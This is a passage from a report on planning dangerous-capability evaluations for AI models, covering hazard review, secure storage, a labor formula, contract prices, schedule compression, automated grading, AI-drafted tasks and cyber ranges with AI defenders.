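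One laboratory study has both kinds of review. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, were funding a large uplift study. Novices would attempt a multi-step procedure at Biosafety Level 2, the second lowest of four levels of laboratory precautions.

Participants would go through an ethics board's consent process. A separate advisory board of biosafety and national security experts would then review all results before publication. This review would determine whether and when the results came out, so the researchers could not promise a publication date at the start.

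The Frontier Model Forum doesn't say how long either review took, but the study's dates suggest a rough upper limit. The announced design closely resembles that of the eight-week trial of 153 novices whose paper appeared in February 2026. If they are the same study, about eight months passed between the announcement and the paper. Subtracting the eight weeks of laboratory work leaves about six months for recruitment, ethics approval, analysis, writing and the advisory board's review, which probably took only a small part of that time.

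Ethics approval needn't delay a project if the team applies early. Suppose a board takes six weeks and the team needs eight weeks to write tasks and train graders. Applying at the start of those eight weeks adds nothing to the schedule, unless the tasks change so much that the board has to review them again. Applying only after the tasks are finished adds six weeks.

Projects can also need export-control advice early. Export laws can restrict the transfer of technical knowledge as well as goods, and in the United States sharing controlled information with a foreign national can count as an export even when both people are in the same room. WMDP reports taking legal advice on export controls before releasing its questions, but does not report how long this took. A private set may need advice sooner than a public one, because authors and validators in several countries exchange drafts long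 before anyone considers publication.

### Secure storage

A project needs secure storage before anyone writes the first sensitive item. An engineer may need only a few days to set it up, but the institution has to approve the system and decide who gets access. Drafts, validators' notes and models' answers need protection too, and a detailed model answer may be more dangerous than the question it answers.

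The format of test items can reduce how much information needs protecting. Ackerman and colleagues prepared the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark in several versions, including one that replaces the name of each bacterium with a general label, and the evaluator fills in the names before running the test. The team says that leaving out answer keys also lowers the information hazard of including dangerous pathogens. Omitting the keys therefore adds grading work but saves some security work.

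Specialists also need a workable way to access the material. In the benchmark's trial run, 12 specialists used an established online rating tool and three used a prototype. All three prototype users had technical problems and eventually switched to the established tool. Nobody had to repeat any work, because staff had prepared copies of that tool in advance and could transfer the finished ratings. A locked-down system that failed this way could be harder to replace at short notice.

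### Publication of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The Forum's June 2025 update also gives the clearest public example of an information-hazard review. Nemesys Insights had completed the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark earlier that year with money from the AI Safety Fund, which works with the Forum. The Forum said the dataset, the tool for using it and the research papers would be released pending an information-hazard review. Ackerman and colleagues posted the paper on how they built the prompts on December 9, 2025.

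Publication therefore came roughly six months after the update, and even longer after the benchmark was finished. The review may have been much shorter. The Forum does not say when the review began, and some of the six months may have gone into writing and editing the papers.

The delay did not stop people from using the benchmark. Before the papers came out, the team had finished the trial run, in which specialists graded 942 of a model's responses. A developer with private access could have done the same and acted on the results at once.

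According to the same update, SecureBio had also completed the Virology Capabilities Test earlier in 2025, and by June its 322 questions were already available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on the subject. Restricted sharing let them use the test without its questions becoming public.

Publication can also lag behind use for ordinary reasons. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes how the team checked ABC-Bench's robot task on a real laboratory robot in June 2025, but the ABC-Bench paper came out in 2026. Analysis and writing could account for much of that gap, so a late paper is weak evidence of a slow hazard review.

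Plans should use the first usable result as the end date and list publication separately. A review before publication does not delay a developer waiting for its own evaluation, but it does delay anyone without private access, which may include smaller developers and independent researchers.

### Are the reviews heavier than the content warrants?

Nobody can recall a dangerous item once it is public. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of attention hazards, in which a report can increase a risk simply by making more people aware of how they might misuse AI. Its *AI-Bio Workstream* therefore commits the Forum to publishing material on AI and biological threats only after domain experts have reviewed it.

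A list of prompts like the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark could help an attacker decide what to ask a model, even if the list includes no answers. The results can be sensitive too. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they tested because it refused few of the prompts, and naming it could have directed attackers to it.

Most items in a set may be harmless, which is an argument against heavy review. WMDP's reviewers judged only about 7% of its biology questions too sensitive to release. Withholding the whole biology set would have kept more than 1,500 acceptable questions from other researchers. But WMDP's questions mostly tested facts, and the sensitive share could be much higher in a set about planning or troubleshooting.

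Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes. Reed and colleagues found that the developers' reports they examined already left out many details that outsiders need for a meaningful review. If reviewers hold back the methods as well as the items, outsiders can't judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor test. Security rules can also limit outside review. Open Philanthropy argues that outside evaluators already have too little access to models, and that stricter security requirements will make access harder.

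A board that can delay results indefinitely might also distort the published evidence, because it has more reason to hold back a study that finds a large benefit to novices than one that finds none. If boards often did this, the public record would look more reassuring than the full set of studies. An advisory board could reduce the problem by announcing that a study had finished, even if it withheld the findings.

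Security clearances are hard to justify for work that uses no classified information. ABC-Bench let freelance biologists attempt its sensitive design task after a résumé check. Requiring a Secret clearance could have delayed the first attempt by more than six months.

Careful review is most justified for sensitive items, detailed model answers and results that identify a poorly protected model. It is much less justified for the number of authors, the hours they worked and the share of drafts rejected. An attacker gains almost nothing from those figures, and other teams need them to plan their own evaluations.

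## Estimating person-months and calendar time for a project

A planner can estimate the labor for a new evaluation with one formula. It adds the hours for writing and checking every draft, the hours for piloting the accepted items, and the staff hours that stay roughly the same whatever the size of the set:

*L* = (*N* / *y*)(*a* + *kc*) + *Nph* + *F*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *L* | Total labor in hours |
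| *N* | Number of items accepted into the final set |
| *y* | Yield, the share of drafts that become accepted items |
| *a* | Hours an author spends on each draft, revision included |
| *k* | Number of validators who check each draft |
| *c* | Hours each validator spends on a check |
| *p* | Number of people who attempt each accepted item in the pilot |
| *h* | Hours each attempt takes |
| *F* | Fixed staff hours, for threat modeling, management, engineering and security review |

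*N* / *y* is the number of drafts the project has to commission, and each draft takes *a* + *kc* hours of specialist time. (In the earlier cost example *c* was a share of drafts, but here it is a number of hours.)

The formula counts every check for every draft, so it overstates the labor if validators reject weak drafts early. It leaves out the labor of grading each new model's answers, which a project with open-ended questions should estimate separately.

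### A set of 300 written questions

Suppose a project needs 300 short-answer questions and half the drafts will be accepted. The authors have to write 600 drafts, which takes 2,400 hours at four hours each. Two validators each spend an hour checking every draft, which adds 1,200 hours. In the pilot, three people each spend an hour on every accepted question, which adds 900 hours. With 600 fixed staff hours, the total is 5,100 hours, or 34 person-months.

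Calendar time depends on how many hours the specialists can offer each week. Twenty specialists who each work five hours a week supply 100 hours, so the 3,600 hours of writing and checking take them 36 weeks. If the stages follow one another, and contracting takes 12 weeks, piloting 6 and the final security review 8, the whole project takes 62 weeks.

| Specialists | Weeks of writing and checking | Other weeks | Total weeks |
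|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| 40 | 18 | 26 | 44 |
| 80 | 9 | 26 | 35 |

Doubling the number of specialists saves 18 weeks, and doubling it again saves only nine. Adding more specialists cannot bring the total below 26 weeks. The larger groups also add some labor. We assumed earlier that judging samples and giving instructions takes four hours per author, so 60 more authors would add 240 hours, or 1.6 person-months.

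Two of these assumptions leave little slack. Fitting 900 hours of piloting into six weeks takes 150 hours a week, or 30 participants working five hours a week each. Some could be the project's own specialists, as long as nobody pilots a question they wrote or checked. The 600 fixed hours allow less than ten hours a week over 62 weeks. A full-time project manager alone would work about 2,150 hours in that time, raising the total from 34 person-months to at least 44.

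### Replacing assumptions with published figures

The next table shows the estimate recalculated with published inputs where they exist, followed by estimates from the same formula for ten agentic biology tasks and one cyber range. Each input is reported (R), derived from published figures (D) or assumed (A). All four estimates assume six weeks of piloting and eight of review.

| Input | Questions, illustrative | Questions, sourced | Biology tasks | Cyber range |
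|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted items (*N*) | 300 A | 300 A | 10 A | 1 A |
| Yield (*y*) | 50% A | 46% D | 39% D | 100% A |
| Author hours per draft (*a*) | 4 A | 4 A | 40 R | 769 D |
| Validators per draft (*k*) | 2 A | 2 R | 2 A | 1 A |
| Hours per check (*c*) | 1 A | 0.5 R | 5 R | 70 D |
| Pilot attempts per item (*p*) | 3 A | 3 A | 12 D | 4 A |
| Hours per attempt (*h*) | 1 A | 0.5 R | 4.9 D | 20 R |
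| Fixed staff hours (*F*) | 600 A | 600 A | 600 A | 600 A |
| Specialist hours per week | 100 A | 100 A | 50 A | 105 A |
| Weeks of contracting | 12 A | 26 D | 16 D | 12 D |
| Labor in person-months | 34.0 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| Calendar time in weeks | 62 | 73 | 56 | 34 |

For the written questions, the yield comes from the Bacterial Biothreat queries, and the figure of two checks per question comes from WMDP. The estimate allows half an hour for each check and each attempt, which is the most time experts had for a Virology Capabilities Test question. These sourced inputs lower the labor estimate by about five person-months, but the hours a question writer spends on a draft are still an assumption, and drafting makes up about 60% of the new total.

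Contracting took longer than the illustrative 12 weeks in two examples of chemical and biological evaluations. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), a call for bids on tests for AISI, came out on August 13, 2024, and DSIT signed the contract 26 weeks later, on February 10, 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) on April 22, 2025, and made an award 16 weeks later, on August 14.

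The biology estimate borrows more from other fields. Its yield comes from *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work that used 71 expert reviewers and kept 406 of 1,051 candidate tasks. The 40 hours per draft come from *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which cites over 40 hours of work per task for FrontierCode, a human-written coding benchmark. If those hours already include checking and discarded drafts, the formula counts some work twice, and the biology total should be 10.6 person-months instead of 16.5.

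The pilot figures for biology are firmer. They come from the 175 hours that Liu and colleagues recorded for ABC-Bench across 36 attempts, two of them incomplete.

For the cyber range, the 769 hours are the midpoint of the earlier estimate for planning the attack, placing the weaknesses and building the network. The hours per attempt are AISI's estimate for The Last Ones. The range's yield is 100% because a buyer who has paid for one network will normally have it repaired rather than discard it. Three people working full time could build and check the range in about eight weeks. The total would be 7.6 person-months at the low end of the building estimate and 12.7 at the high end.

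### Which inputs matter most

In the illustrative written set, drafting accounts for 47% of the hours, checking for 24%, piloting for 18% and fixed staff work for 12%. Yield affects drafting and checking, which together make up 71% of the hours. The table changes one input at a time and assumes that pilot participants always supply 150 hours a week.

| Change to the illustrative set | Person-months | Weeks |
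|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 62 |
| Yield of 25% instead of 50% | 58 | 98 |
| Yield of 75% | 26 | 50 |
| 2 hours per draft instead of 4 | 26 | 50 |
| 8 hours per draft | 50 | 86 |
| 1 pilot attempt per item instead of 3 | 30 | 58 |
| 6 pilot attempts per item | 40 | 68 |

If the actual yield is 25 percentage points below the estimate, the added work is three times the work saved when it is 25 points above. Errors in the yield and in the hours per draft also compound. If the yield is 25% and each draft takes eight hours, the same set takes 90 person-months of labor and 146 weeks of calendar time (nearly three years).

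A team can estimate its yield from a trial batch before committing to a full budget. In this example, writing and checking 20 drafts takes 120 hours, and the accepted ones count toward the final set. If 10 of the 20 are accepted, the true yield is probably between 28% and 72%, so the total would be between 27 and 53 person-months. If 25 of 50 are accepted, the likely range narrows to between 29 and 43 person-months. The batch should include every type of question in the plan, because an easy first batch would make the yield look too high.

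Yield also depends on where the count of drafts begins. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines known vulnerabilities into small test networks. The software screened 23,789 combinations, rejected most without building anything, and deployed 1,840. Of these, 1,148 could be attacked from start to finish. The yield is 62% of the networks deployed but only 5% of the combinations screened. A planner can use either figure if the hours per draft are averaged over the same group. Pairing the 5% yield with the time to deploy a network would overestimate the work many times over.

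Estimates of how long an item takes can also be wrong. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks, experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. The original experts had estimated an average of 1.70 hours per task, but the tasks took 1.37 hours on average. The paper reports a 33% overestimate, but those averages imply 24%. Planners who rely on such estimates may set aside too much time for piloting, at least for office tasks.

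Those 96 tasks were a fifth of the set and each was attempted once, so *p* is only 0.2. At that rate, the pilot of 300 questions would take 60 hours instead of 900, and the total would fall from 34 person-months to 28. But testing fewer questions would lower quality. Of the 96 tasks, 10% had a minor problem. If the 300 questions had problems at the same rate, about 24 of the 240 that nobody had attempted would still have one, unless a correction to one question also applied to others. The APEX-Agents team did apply its corrections to the rest of its set.

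### The GDPval estimate

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, made this kind of calculation for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in 44 occupations, to compare its cost with that of their own machine-written questions. For each occupation, they multiplied 30 tasks by five reviews and by 109 minutes per review, which gives 272.5 hours, and then multiplied the hours by the occupation's average wage.

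The reviews take 11,990 hours (80 person-months) across 44 occupations. Wan and colleagues put the cost at $566,296, an average of about $47 an hour. They rate their confidence in the estimate as "low-to-medium" and think it is probably a lower bound.

The weakest input is review time. OpenAI reported that experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's output, and Wan and colleagues used that figure to estimate how long it takes to review a task while it is being written. Checking a task before anyone has attempted it could take much less time, or more if the reviewer has to work out the answer.

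The estimate covers only the checking part of the formula, with *k* = 5 and *c* = 1.8 hours. Wan and colleagues left out drafting because OpenAI had not published the hours. Four hours of drafting for each of the 1,320 tasks would add 35 person-months, even if OpenAI discarded no drafts. Five reviews of 109 minutes each would raise the total for the illustrative set of 300 questions from 34 person-months to 62. Checking may therefore take a substantial share of the labor when a project's items are long professional tasks.

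### Testing the formula on real totals

None of the projects described so far has published its total hours, so the formula can't be checked against any of those hazard evaluations. A close substitute is *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web. Building its 130 tasks and the software that grades them took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight per task. With the illustrative inputs and no pilot, the formula gives 2,160 hours, about twice the reported minimum.

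The formula fits WMDP much worse. With the illustrative inputs, its 4,157 questions would take 420 person-months and cost $6.3 million at $100 an hour, about 30 times the published minimum of $200,000. Li and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that each needed minutes of work instead of hours, and they report no human pilot. The formula would match the published minimum if it counted only the 14 minutes of writing and the five-minute readings from the earlier calculation, with no discarded drafts and no fixed staff hours, but this would not test the formula, because the 14 minutes were calculated from the same budget.

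Government contracts offer another test, though they give prices instead of hours. DSIT publishes notices of the contracts it awards for AISI:

- DSIT (2024) hired FutureHouse to supply biology evaluations in which models use software tools.
- The consulting company Deloitte won two contracts for chemical and biological tests, announced in DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) and DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025).
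- DSIT (2025) bought cyber ranges that imitate company networks from a supplier listed as SpecOpsInc, probably SpecterOps, which built AISI's first ranges.
- DSIT (2025) bought ranges that imitate critical infrastructure from Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company.
- For uplift studies, DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) names Imperial College Projects as the supplier in biology, and DSIT (2025) names RAND Europe in cyber.

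The last column converts each price to person-months of labor, assuming a rate of £100 an hour including overheads. At £200 an hour, the person-months would halve.

| Contract | Price | Length | Person-months at £100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-based biology tests | £235,084 | 8 weeks | 16 |
| First Deloitte contract | £400,000 | Not stated | 27 |
| Second Deloitte contract | £950,000 | 12 months | 63 |
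| Company-network ranges | £999,600 | 7 weeks | 67 |
| Critical-infrastructure ranges | £590,500 | 26 weeks | 39 |
| Laboratory uplift trial in biology | £210,281 | Not stated | 14 |
| Cyber uplift studies | £692,955 | 39 weeks | 46 |

The biology and chemistry prices are broadly consistent with the formula. None of these notices gives a number of items, but the formula can be solved for the number each price would cover. With the illustrative inputs, the first Deloitte contract would pay for about 230 written questions, which is plausible given that the Virology Capabilities Test has 322. FutureHouse's price would cover about nine agentic tasks.

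FutureHouse would have needed about eight people working full time to do that much work in eight weeks. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, and work was due to start three weeks later. That speed is more realistic for a supplier with staff already in place than for one that still has to recruit part-time specialists.

The second Deloitte contract covers more than a question set. At £100 an hour, 300 written questions would cost £510,000, just over half the contract price. Deloitte also has to provide expert grading and support AISI's human uplift studies, and it expected to pay about 9% of the contract price to a subcontractor for laboratory work. The project was due to take about 78 weeks, with 26 weeks of contracting followed by 12 months of work. That is five weeks longer than the sourced estimate for 300 written questions.

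The formula does worse on cyber ranges. At £100 an hour, it puts the price of one range at about £152,000, so the contract for company networks would have paid for between six and seven. The notice lists "networks and scenarios" but gives no number. If DSIT received only one or two large ranges, the price of each was several times the formula's estimate.

The same contract's seven-week length is also hard to reconcile with its price of £999,600. At £100 an hour, spending that much on labor would take more than 40 people working full time. The supplier probably charged a higher rate, started from ready-made scenarios or billed for more than labor. Equipment can be a substantial part of a range's cost, and Ghanem describes AISI running its ranges on powerful dedicated servers. The formula covers only labor, so a range budget needs separate lines for hardware, software licenses and hosting.

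The formula fits uplift studies only if the emphasis shifts to participants, who supply most of the hours. AISI planned about 20 uplift studies under a £5 million contract for recruiting and paying participants. The studies would average 200 people, each taking part for about four hours. One such study takes 800 participant hours, or 5.3 person-months, excluding the time needed to grade the participants' plans.

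The Imperial laboratory trial in biology had to compare people helped by internet search, a model or a human expert. At £100 an hour, its whole price would buy 14 person-months, far less than the 61 person-months of participants' time estimated earlier for the trial with 153 novices. The Imperial trial must have been much smaller, or have paid participants much less than that rate.

### Ceilings, funds and shared budgets

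Headline budgets can mislead because some are upper limits. Under a basic ordering agreement, a US agency settles general terms with a supplier and then orders work in pieces. SecureBio's agreement with NIST for chemical and biological evaluations has a ceiling of $3 million, which at $100 an hour would pay for 200 person-months. But Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a commercial record of federal contracts, lists only $331,800 of committed money, enough for 22 person-months at that rate. Signature Science (2025), another supplier, announced the same kind of agreement with the same ceiling.

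Other budgets cover several projects or kinds of work. DSIT (2025) reports a £2.3 million, 23-week contract to run a fund for obtaining outside evaluations for AISI. That amount would buy four sets of 300 written questions at the formula's price, or nearly ten packages at FutureHouse's price. AISI wanted to "massively increase" its number of evaluations, so it probably expected most of them to be smaller and cheaper.

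In the European Union's tender, the lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was worth €1.8 million and the cyber lot €2 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong. At €100 an hour, €1.8 million pays for 120 person-months over the three years. The same budget has to cover workshops and red-teaming as well as new tests, and SecureBio is also to handle quality assurance and human baselines. If half the money went to new written questions, it would pay for fewer than two sets of 300.

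### How to recognize an underbudgeted proposal

An applicant who counts only the work visible in the finished product can easily arrive at a third of the real figure. For example, a proposal for the same 300 questions that included only four author hours per question and 600 staff hours would total 1,800 hours, or 12 person-months.

| What the budget includes | Hours added | Person-months so far |
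|---|---|---|
| 300 drafts and fixed staff | 1,800 | 12 |
| 300 more drafts, to replace discarded ones | 1,200 | 20 |
| Two checks of each of the 600 drafts | 1,200 | 28 |
| Three pilot attempts at each accepted question | 900 | 34 |

The proposed schedule would also be too short. Twenty part-time specialists could write 300 drafts in 12 weeks, but they would need 36 weeks to write and check 600 drafts.

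A funder who sees any of the following should ask for a new estimate:

- the number of drafts is the same as the number of final items;
- there are no validator hours, or the authors are to check their own work;
- the pilot has a payment for participants but no hours for recruiting and vetting them;
- open answers have no graders, or the budget covers grading for only one model when the funder wants to test several;
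- the schedule is the total number of hours divided by the team's weekly hours, with no time for contracts or review;
- the project manager's hours run out when the writing ends.

The DSIT notice for company networks is a useful checklist for estimating the work in a cyber range. The supplier had to deliver a specification of the network and its tasks, a solution for each task, an automatic grader, human baselines and an estimate of the expertise required. A bid that prices only the network omits the work needed to show that a model's score is meaningful.

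A low bid can be sound if the applicant already owns tested items or the buyer wants simple multiple-choice questions like WMDP's. The applicant should be able to say which input is lower than usual and show evidence for it. For a claimed yield of 80%, the evidence would be a record of how many drafts an earlier project commissioned and how many it accepted.

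## Which steps can be shortened and by how much

In the 62-week example, using 80 specialists instead of 20 cut the total to 35 weeks. A real project would save less, because the calculation leaves out the time newcomers need to become fully productive and any shortage of people to check what they write.

### Why more authors save less than expected

New authors need training, and their early drafts fail more often because the authors are still learning what validators will accept. Suppose training takes four hours per author, and 25% of an author's first five drafts pass checking, compared with 50% of later ones. If a larger team writes the same total number of drafts, more of them will be among their author's first five.

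| Specialists | Drafts needed | Hours of training, writing and checking | Weeks | Weeks if nobody had to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 650 | 3,980 | 40 | 36 |
| 40 | 700 | 4,360 | 22 | 18 |
| 80 | 800 | 5,120 | 13 | 9 |

Going from 20 to 80 specialists still saves 27 weeks, but it takes 1,140 more hours of work, or 7.6 person-months.

A shortage of validators can set a harder limit. If only six people in a narrow field are qualified to check the questions, and each has five hours a week to spare, the 1,200 hours of checks take 40 weeks, however many authors the project hires. Authors and validators often come from the same small group, so the project would do better to keep those six people for checking and find its authors elsewhere.

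A security reviewer can suddenly become a bottleneck. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals, an item spends an average of 1/(*μ* − *λ*) weeks with the reviewer, where *μ* is the number of items the reviewer can handle per week and *λ* is the number that arrive per week on average. If the reviewer can handle 20 items and 10 arrive, the average time is half a working day. It rises to two and a half days if 18 arrive and two weeks if 19.5 arrive. Doubling the number of authors could therefore turn a same-day review into a growing backlog, which a second part-time reviewer would prevent.

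### How far Brooks's law applies

The best-known argument against adding staff is Brooks's claim in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He calls this an outrageous oversimplification but supports it with an example.

Three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work. After two months they have finished only the work planned for the first month, so nine person-months remain. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. Only the other two make progress that month, which leaves seven person-months of work for five people to do in the last month.

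Brooks concludes that the project finishes as late with five people as it would have with the original three, who would need five months. If training were the only delay from adding people, the five would finish after 4.4 months, because they can do seven person-months of work in 1.4 months. The rest of the delay in his example comes from redividing the tasks among five people, which wastes some of the work already done, and from longer testing.

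Question writers avoid most of the delay that coordination adds to a larger team. Brooks points out that if everyone on a team has to coordinate with everyone else, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 people and 3,160 for 80. But two virologists writing about different procedures have little to discuss, and a project manager can give each a separate list of skills to cover. New writers still need training, and some questions will be duplicates. A cyber range is much more like the software projects Brooks described, because each step of the attack depends on the state of the network after the previous step, so two builders can easily break each other's work.

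Brooks's advice to set aside half of the schedule for testing fits both kinds of project. Most projects he examined spent about half their schedule on testing, though few had planned to. In the 62-week example, checking takes about 12 weeks of the writing stage, piloting takes 6 and the final review takes 8. Together they take about 26 of the 50 weeks after contracting, and faster writing would not shorten them.

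### The open call for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the strongest evidence that a large group can produce expert questions quickly. The organizers opened the call for questions on September 16, 2024, with Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024). Futurism reported a deadline of November 1, less than seven weeks later. After the paper came out in January 2025, the organizers ran a public error-reporting program until March 21. Phan and colleagues settled on the final 2,500 questions on April 3, 199 days after the call opened.

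Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed to the question set of Phan and colleagues, who logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. The public set is about 19% as large, but the share of reviewed questions that was accepted is somewhat higher because the organizers also kept a private set.

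The call was inexpensive for its organizers because contributors were not paid for work on rejected drafts. If each of the 13,000 questions took three hours to write, contributors worked 39,000 hours, or 260 person-months, and the $500,000 prize fund comes to about $13 an hour. Only 550 questions could win money, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, but anyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper.

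Because the organizers worked quickly, they needed a long period of correction afterward. Outside audits in 2025 and 2026 found many wrong answer keys after developers had begun reporting scores. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling as a revised version, cleaned up over a year through outside expert review and internal checks. Its latest release was on September 17, 2026, two years and a day after the call opened.

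Light checking, rather than the open call, probably caused most of the faults. The fuller audit took an estimated 4,200 hours, or just over four hours for each of the exam's contributors. The contributors could have done that much checking in a few weeks, although a question in a very small field might have had only one or two qualified readers.

A hazard project can't copy this approach directly. Humanity's Last Exam barred content related to weapons of mass destruction. A public call for such questions would reveal to thousands of strangers what the evaluators are worried about, and it would collect dangerous answers from unvetted people. An open call could still supply questions about harmless procedures, and a project could invite a closed group to write questions about sensitive ones. If 100 vetted specialists each worked five hours a week, they could write the 600 drafts in the example,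 six each, in about five weeks.

### Panels, reserves and shared sets

A standing panel is a group of authors and validators who are already under contract, trained and approved to see sensitive items. In the example, it would save the 12 weeks of contracting and most of the training. It could save several more months if the work needs security clearances. It does not shorten writing, checking, piloting or review.

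The project has to give the panel enough work to keep it together. Twenty specialists who each spend two hours a week work 2,080 hours a year, or almost 14 person-months. In that time they could write and check about 350 drafts at six hours each, and about 170 would be kept.

Those questions could go into a reserve bank of finished items that the project has neither published nor run on a model. Humanity's Last Exam had such a bank, and Scale Labs reports that harder questions from it replaced easy ones in HLE-Rolling. If a set leaks, a bank can cut the wait for a replacement from about a year to the time needed for a final check.

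A question bank becomes less useful as models improve, because a question that was hard in 2025 may be easy in 2026 even for a model that has never seen it. The project should therefore bank some questions that are harder than it currently needs. It should also recheck old questions before use, since new research can change the correct answer.

Sharing an evaluation saves the most labor. If five developers each built the 300-question set, they would spend 170 person-months between them, while one shared set would take 34. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, found that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model performed on another's tests. A shared set would make those comparisons possible. But a leak or a wrong answer key would spoil the test for all five developers at once. The developers could use part of the saved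 time to check each of the 300 final questions twice more, which would take only four person-months at one hour per check.

### Automated grading

Automated grading saves time on every model tested after the first. It does not produce the first result any sooner, because specialists have to write the rubric and test the software.

*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader built at RAND for written laboratory protocols. The team used it on 11 models asked for step-by-step instructions for common techniques. In preliminary tests, the grader matched human experts who scored answers with the same rubrics. The team says it would take a more rigorous study to establish the grader's accuracy, and that the rubrics still need improvement, including in how they treat the order of steps.

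Even perfect agreement with experts would show only that the software applies the rubric as people do. The rubric can still be wrong, as it may have been when AISI's specialists rejected plans that the software had accepted. The highest-scoring models in the RAND study were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so a project would also have to retest the grader on the longer and more sophisticated answers of current models.

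Grading one model's answers to the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark took an estimated 150 to 300 hours. If software did the grading, and specialists graded one full set of answers to test it and then regraded a tenth of the answers from each of six models, the first year would take them 1.6 to 3.2 person-months instead of 6 to 12. Later years would take about one. If the software disagreed with specialists on 10% of answers, a sample of 100 would put the disagreement rate somewhere between 4% and 16%. That is precise enough to catch a bad grader, but not to determine whether a model scoring close to a safety threshold has crossed it.

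### AI drafting with expert checking

AI models can also write the first drafts. Shaked and Nagisetty (2026), in *OmicsBench*, describe a set of 97 harmless biology tasks that experts and AI agents built together. In each task, an agent analyzes a real dataset through a series of linked steps. The work ran in this order:

- human experts chose published papers and their datasets;
- a writer agent drafted tasks, with the papers' reported results as the answer key;
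- a reviewer agent checked that the paper supported each task and that the answer had not leaked into it, and sent faulty drafts back up to three times;
- software checked the format;
- human experts edited or rejected each remaining task.

The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 5, averaged only 0.57 out of 1, or 0.67 when it got feedback on which answers were wrong and could retry. Some of the shortfall may come from debatable answer keys, because the published analysis is not always the only defensible one. A human baseline would help separate those cases from real mistakes.

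Shaked and Nagisetty don't report the experts' hours, so the saving here is an estimate. Suppose an author in the 300-question example spends one hour choosing a source and editing a machine-written draft, instead of four hours writing one. Two validators still check every draft. If the yield stays at 50%, writing and checking take 18 weeks instead of 36, and total labor falls from 34 person-months to 22. If the yield drops to 25%, the project needs 1,200 drafts, which eliminates the saving. A trial batch would show which yield is more realistic.

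Using AI to draft hazard items brings further difficulties. The project needs a secure drafting system, because otherwise sensitive material goes to an outside company. A model with safeguards may refuse the work. Troubleshooting questions often depend on unpublished experience, which a writer agent that works from papers can't supply. AI drafting is therefore best suited to harmless stand-ins and to data analysis.

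### What the remedies save together

Working in batches can also save time. In the example, the specialists could write six batches of 50 accepted questions and send each to the pilot as soon as it is ready. Only the last batch's pilot and review would then come after the writing. The project would finish in 50 weeks if review time shrinks with batch size, or in 57 if the eight weeks of review are mostly waiting.

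| Change to the 62-week example | Weeks to first result | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many specialists | 44–48 | Contracting, pilot and review, plus more training |
| Six batches | 50–57 | All the labor |
| Standing panel | 50 | Everything after contracting |
| AI drafting, yield unchanged | 44 | All the checking |
| AI drafting, yield halved | 62 | Twice as much checking |
| Automated grading | 62 | Everything before the first run |
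| Batches, standing panel and AI drafting (yield unchanged) | 20–27 | Checking, pilot and review |

The combination in the last row cuts the schedule by more than half without adding any specialists. Writing and checking then take 18 weeks, 12 of which are checking, so extra money should go to validators first.

### Generated challenges and defended cyber ranges

Software can produce cyber tasks faster than biology questions because it can also test the cyber tasks. If a scripted attack works on a generated network, the task is solvable. RangeFactory's 1,148 working networks came from this kind of process.

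*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) surveys several related methods. One produces a family of challenges from a single original by rewriting its code so that it looks different but behaves the same. This helps show whether a model has memorized a published solution, but the new versions are no harder than the original. Another tests models in live hacking competitions, where the organizers have already built new challenges. The evaluator has to wait for the next competition, though, and can't repeat the same test later.

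Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose making cyber ranges harder by adding AI defenders. In these dynamic ranges, a second agent strengthens the machines, watches for intrusions and reacts during the attack, whereas nothing responds to the attacker in an ordinary range. Each time models improve, the builders can give the defender a better model instead of designing a new network.

The attacking agent succeeded on 41% to 100% of targets without defenders, depending on the cyber range, and on 0% to 55% with them. On two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the most effective defense cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero. On a simulated company network, it slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace, and the attacker took over 45% fewer machines.

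A smaller defending model detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than the larger one, but it then locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defense. Some of the team work for Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, which sell security products, so independent tests would be useful.

Dynamic ranges also make scores harder to interpret. If evaluators keep the same defender, attackers will eventually beat it and the range will saturate, but if they upgrade it, they can't compare this year's score with last year's. A hazard evaluation has to include undefended runs too, because a score of zero against a leading AI defender is weak evidence about the danger to a hospital or small company without one. Dynamic ranges therefore stay useful for longer but at least double the number of runs that someone has to monitor and review.

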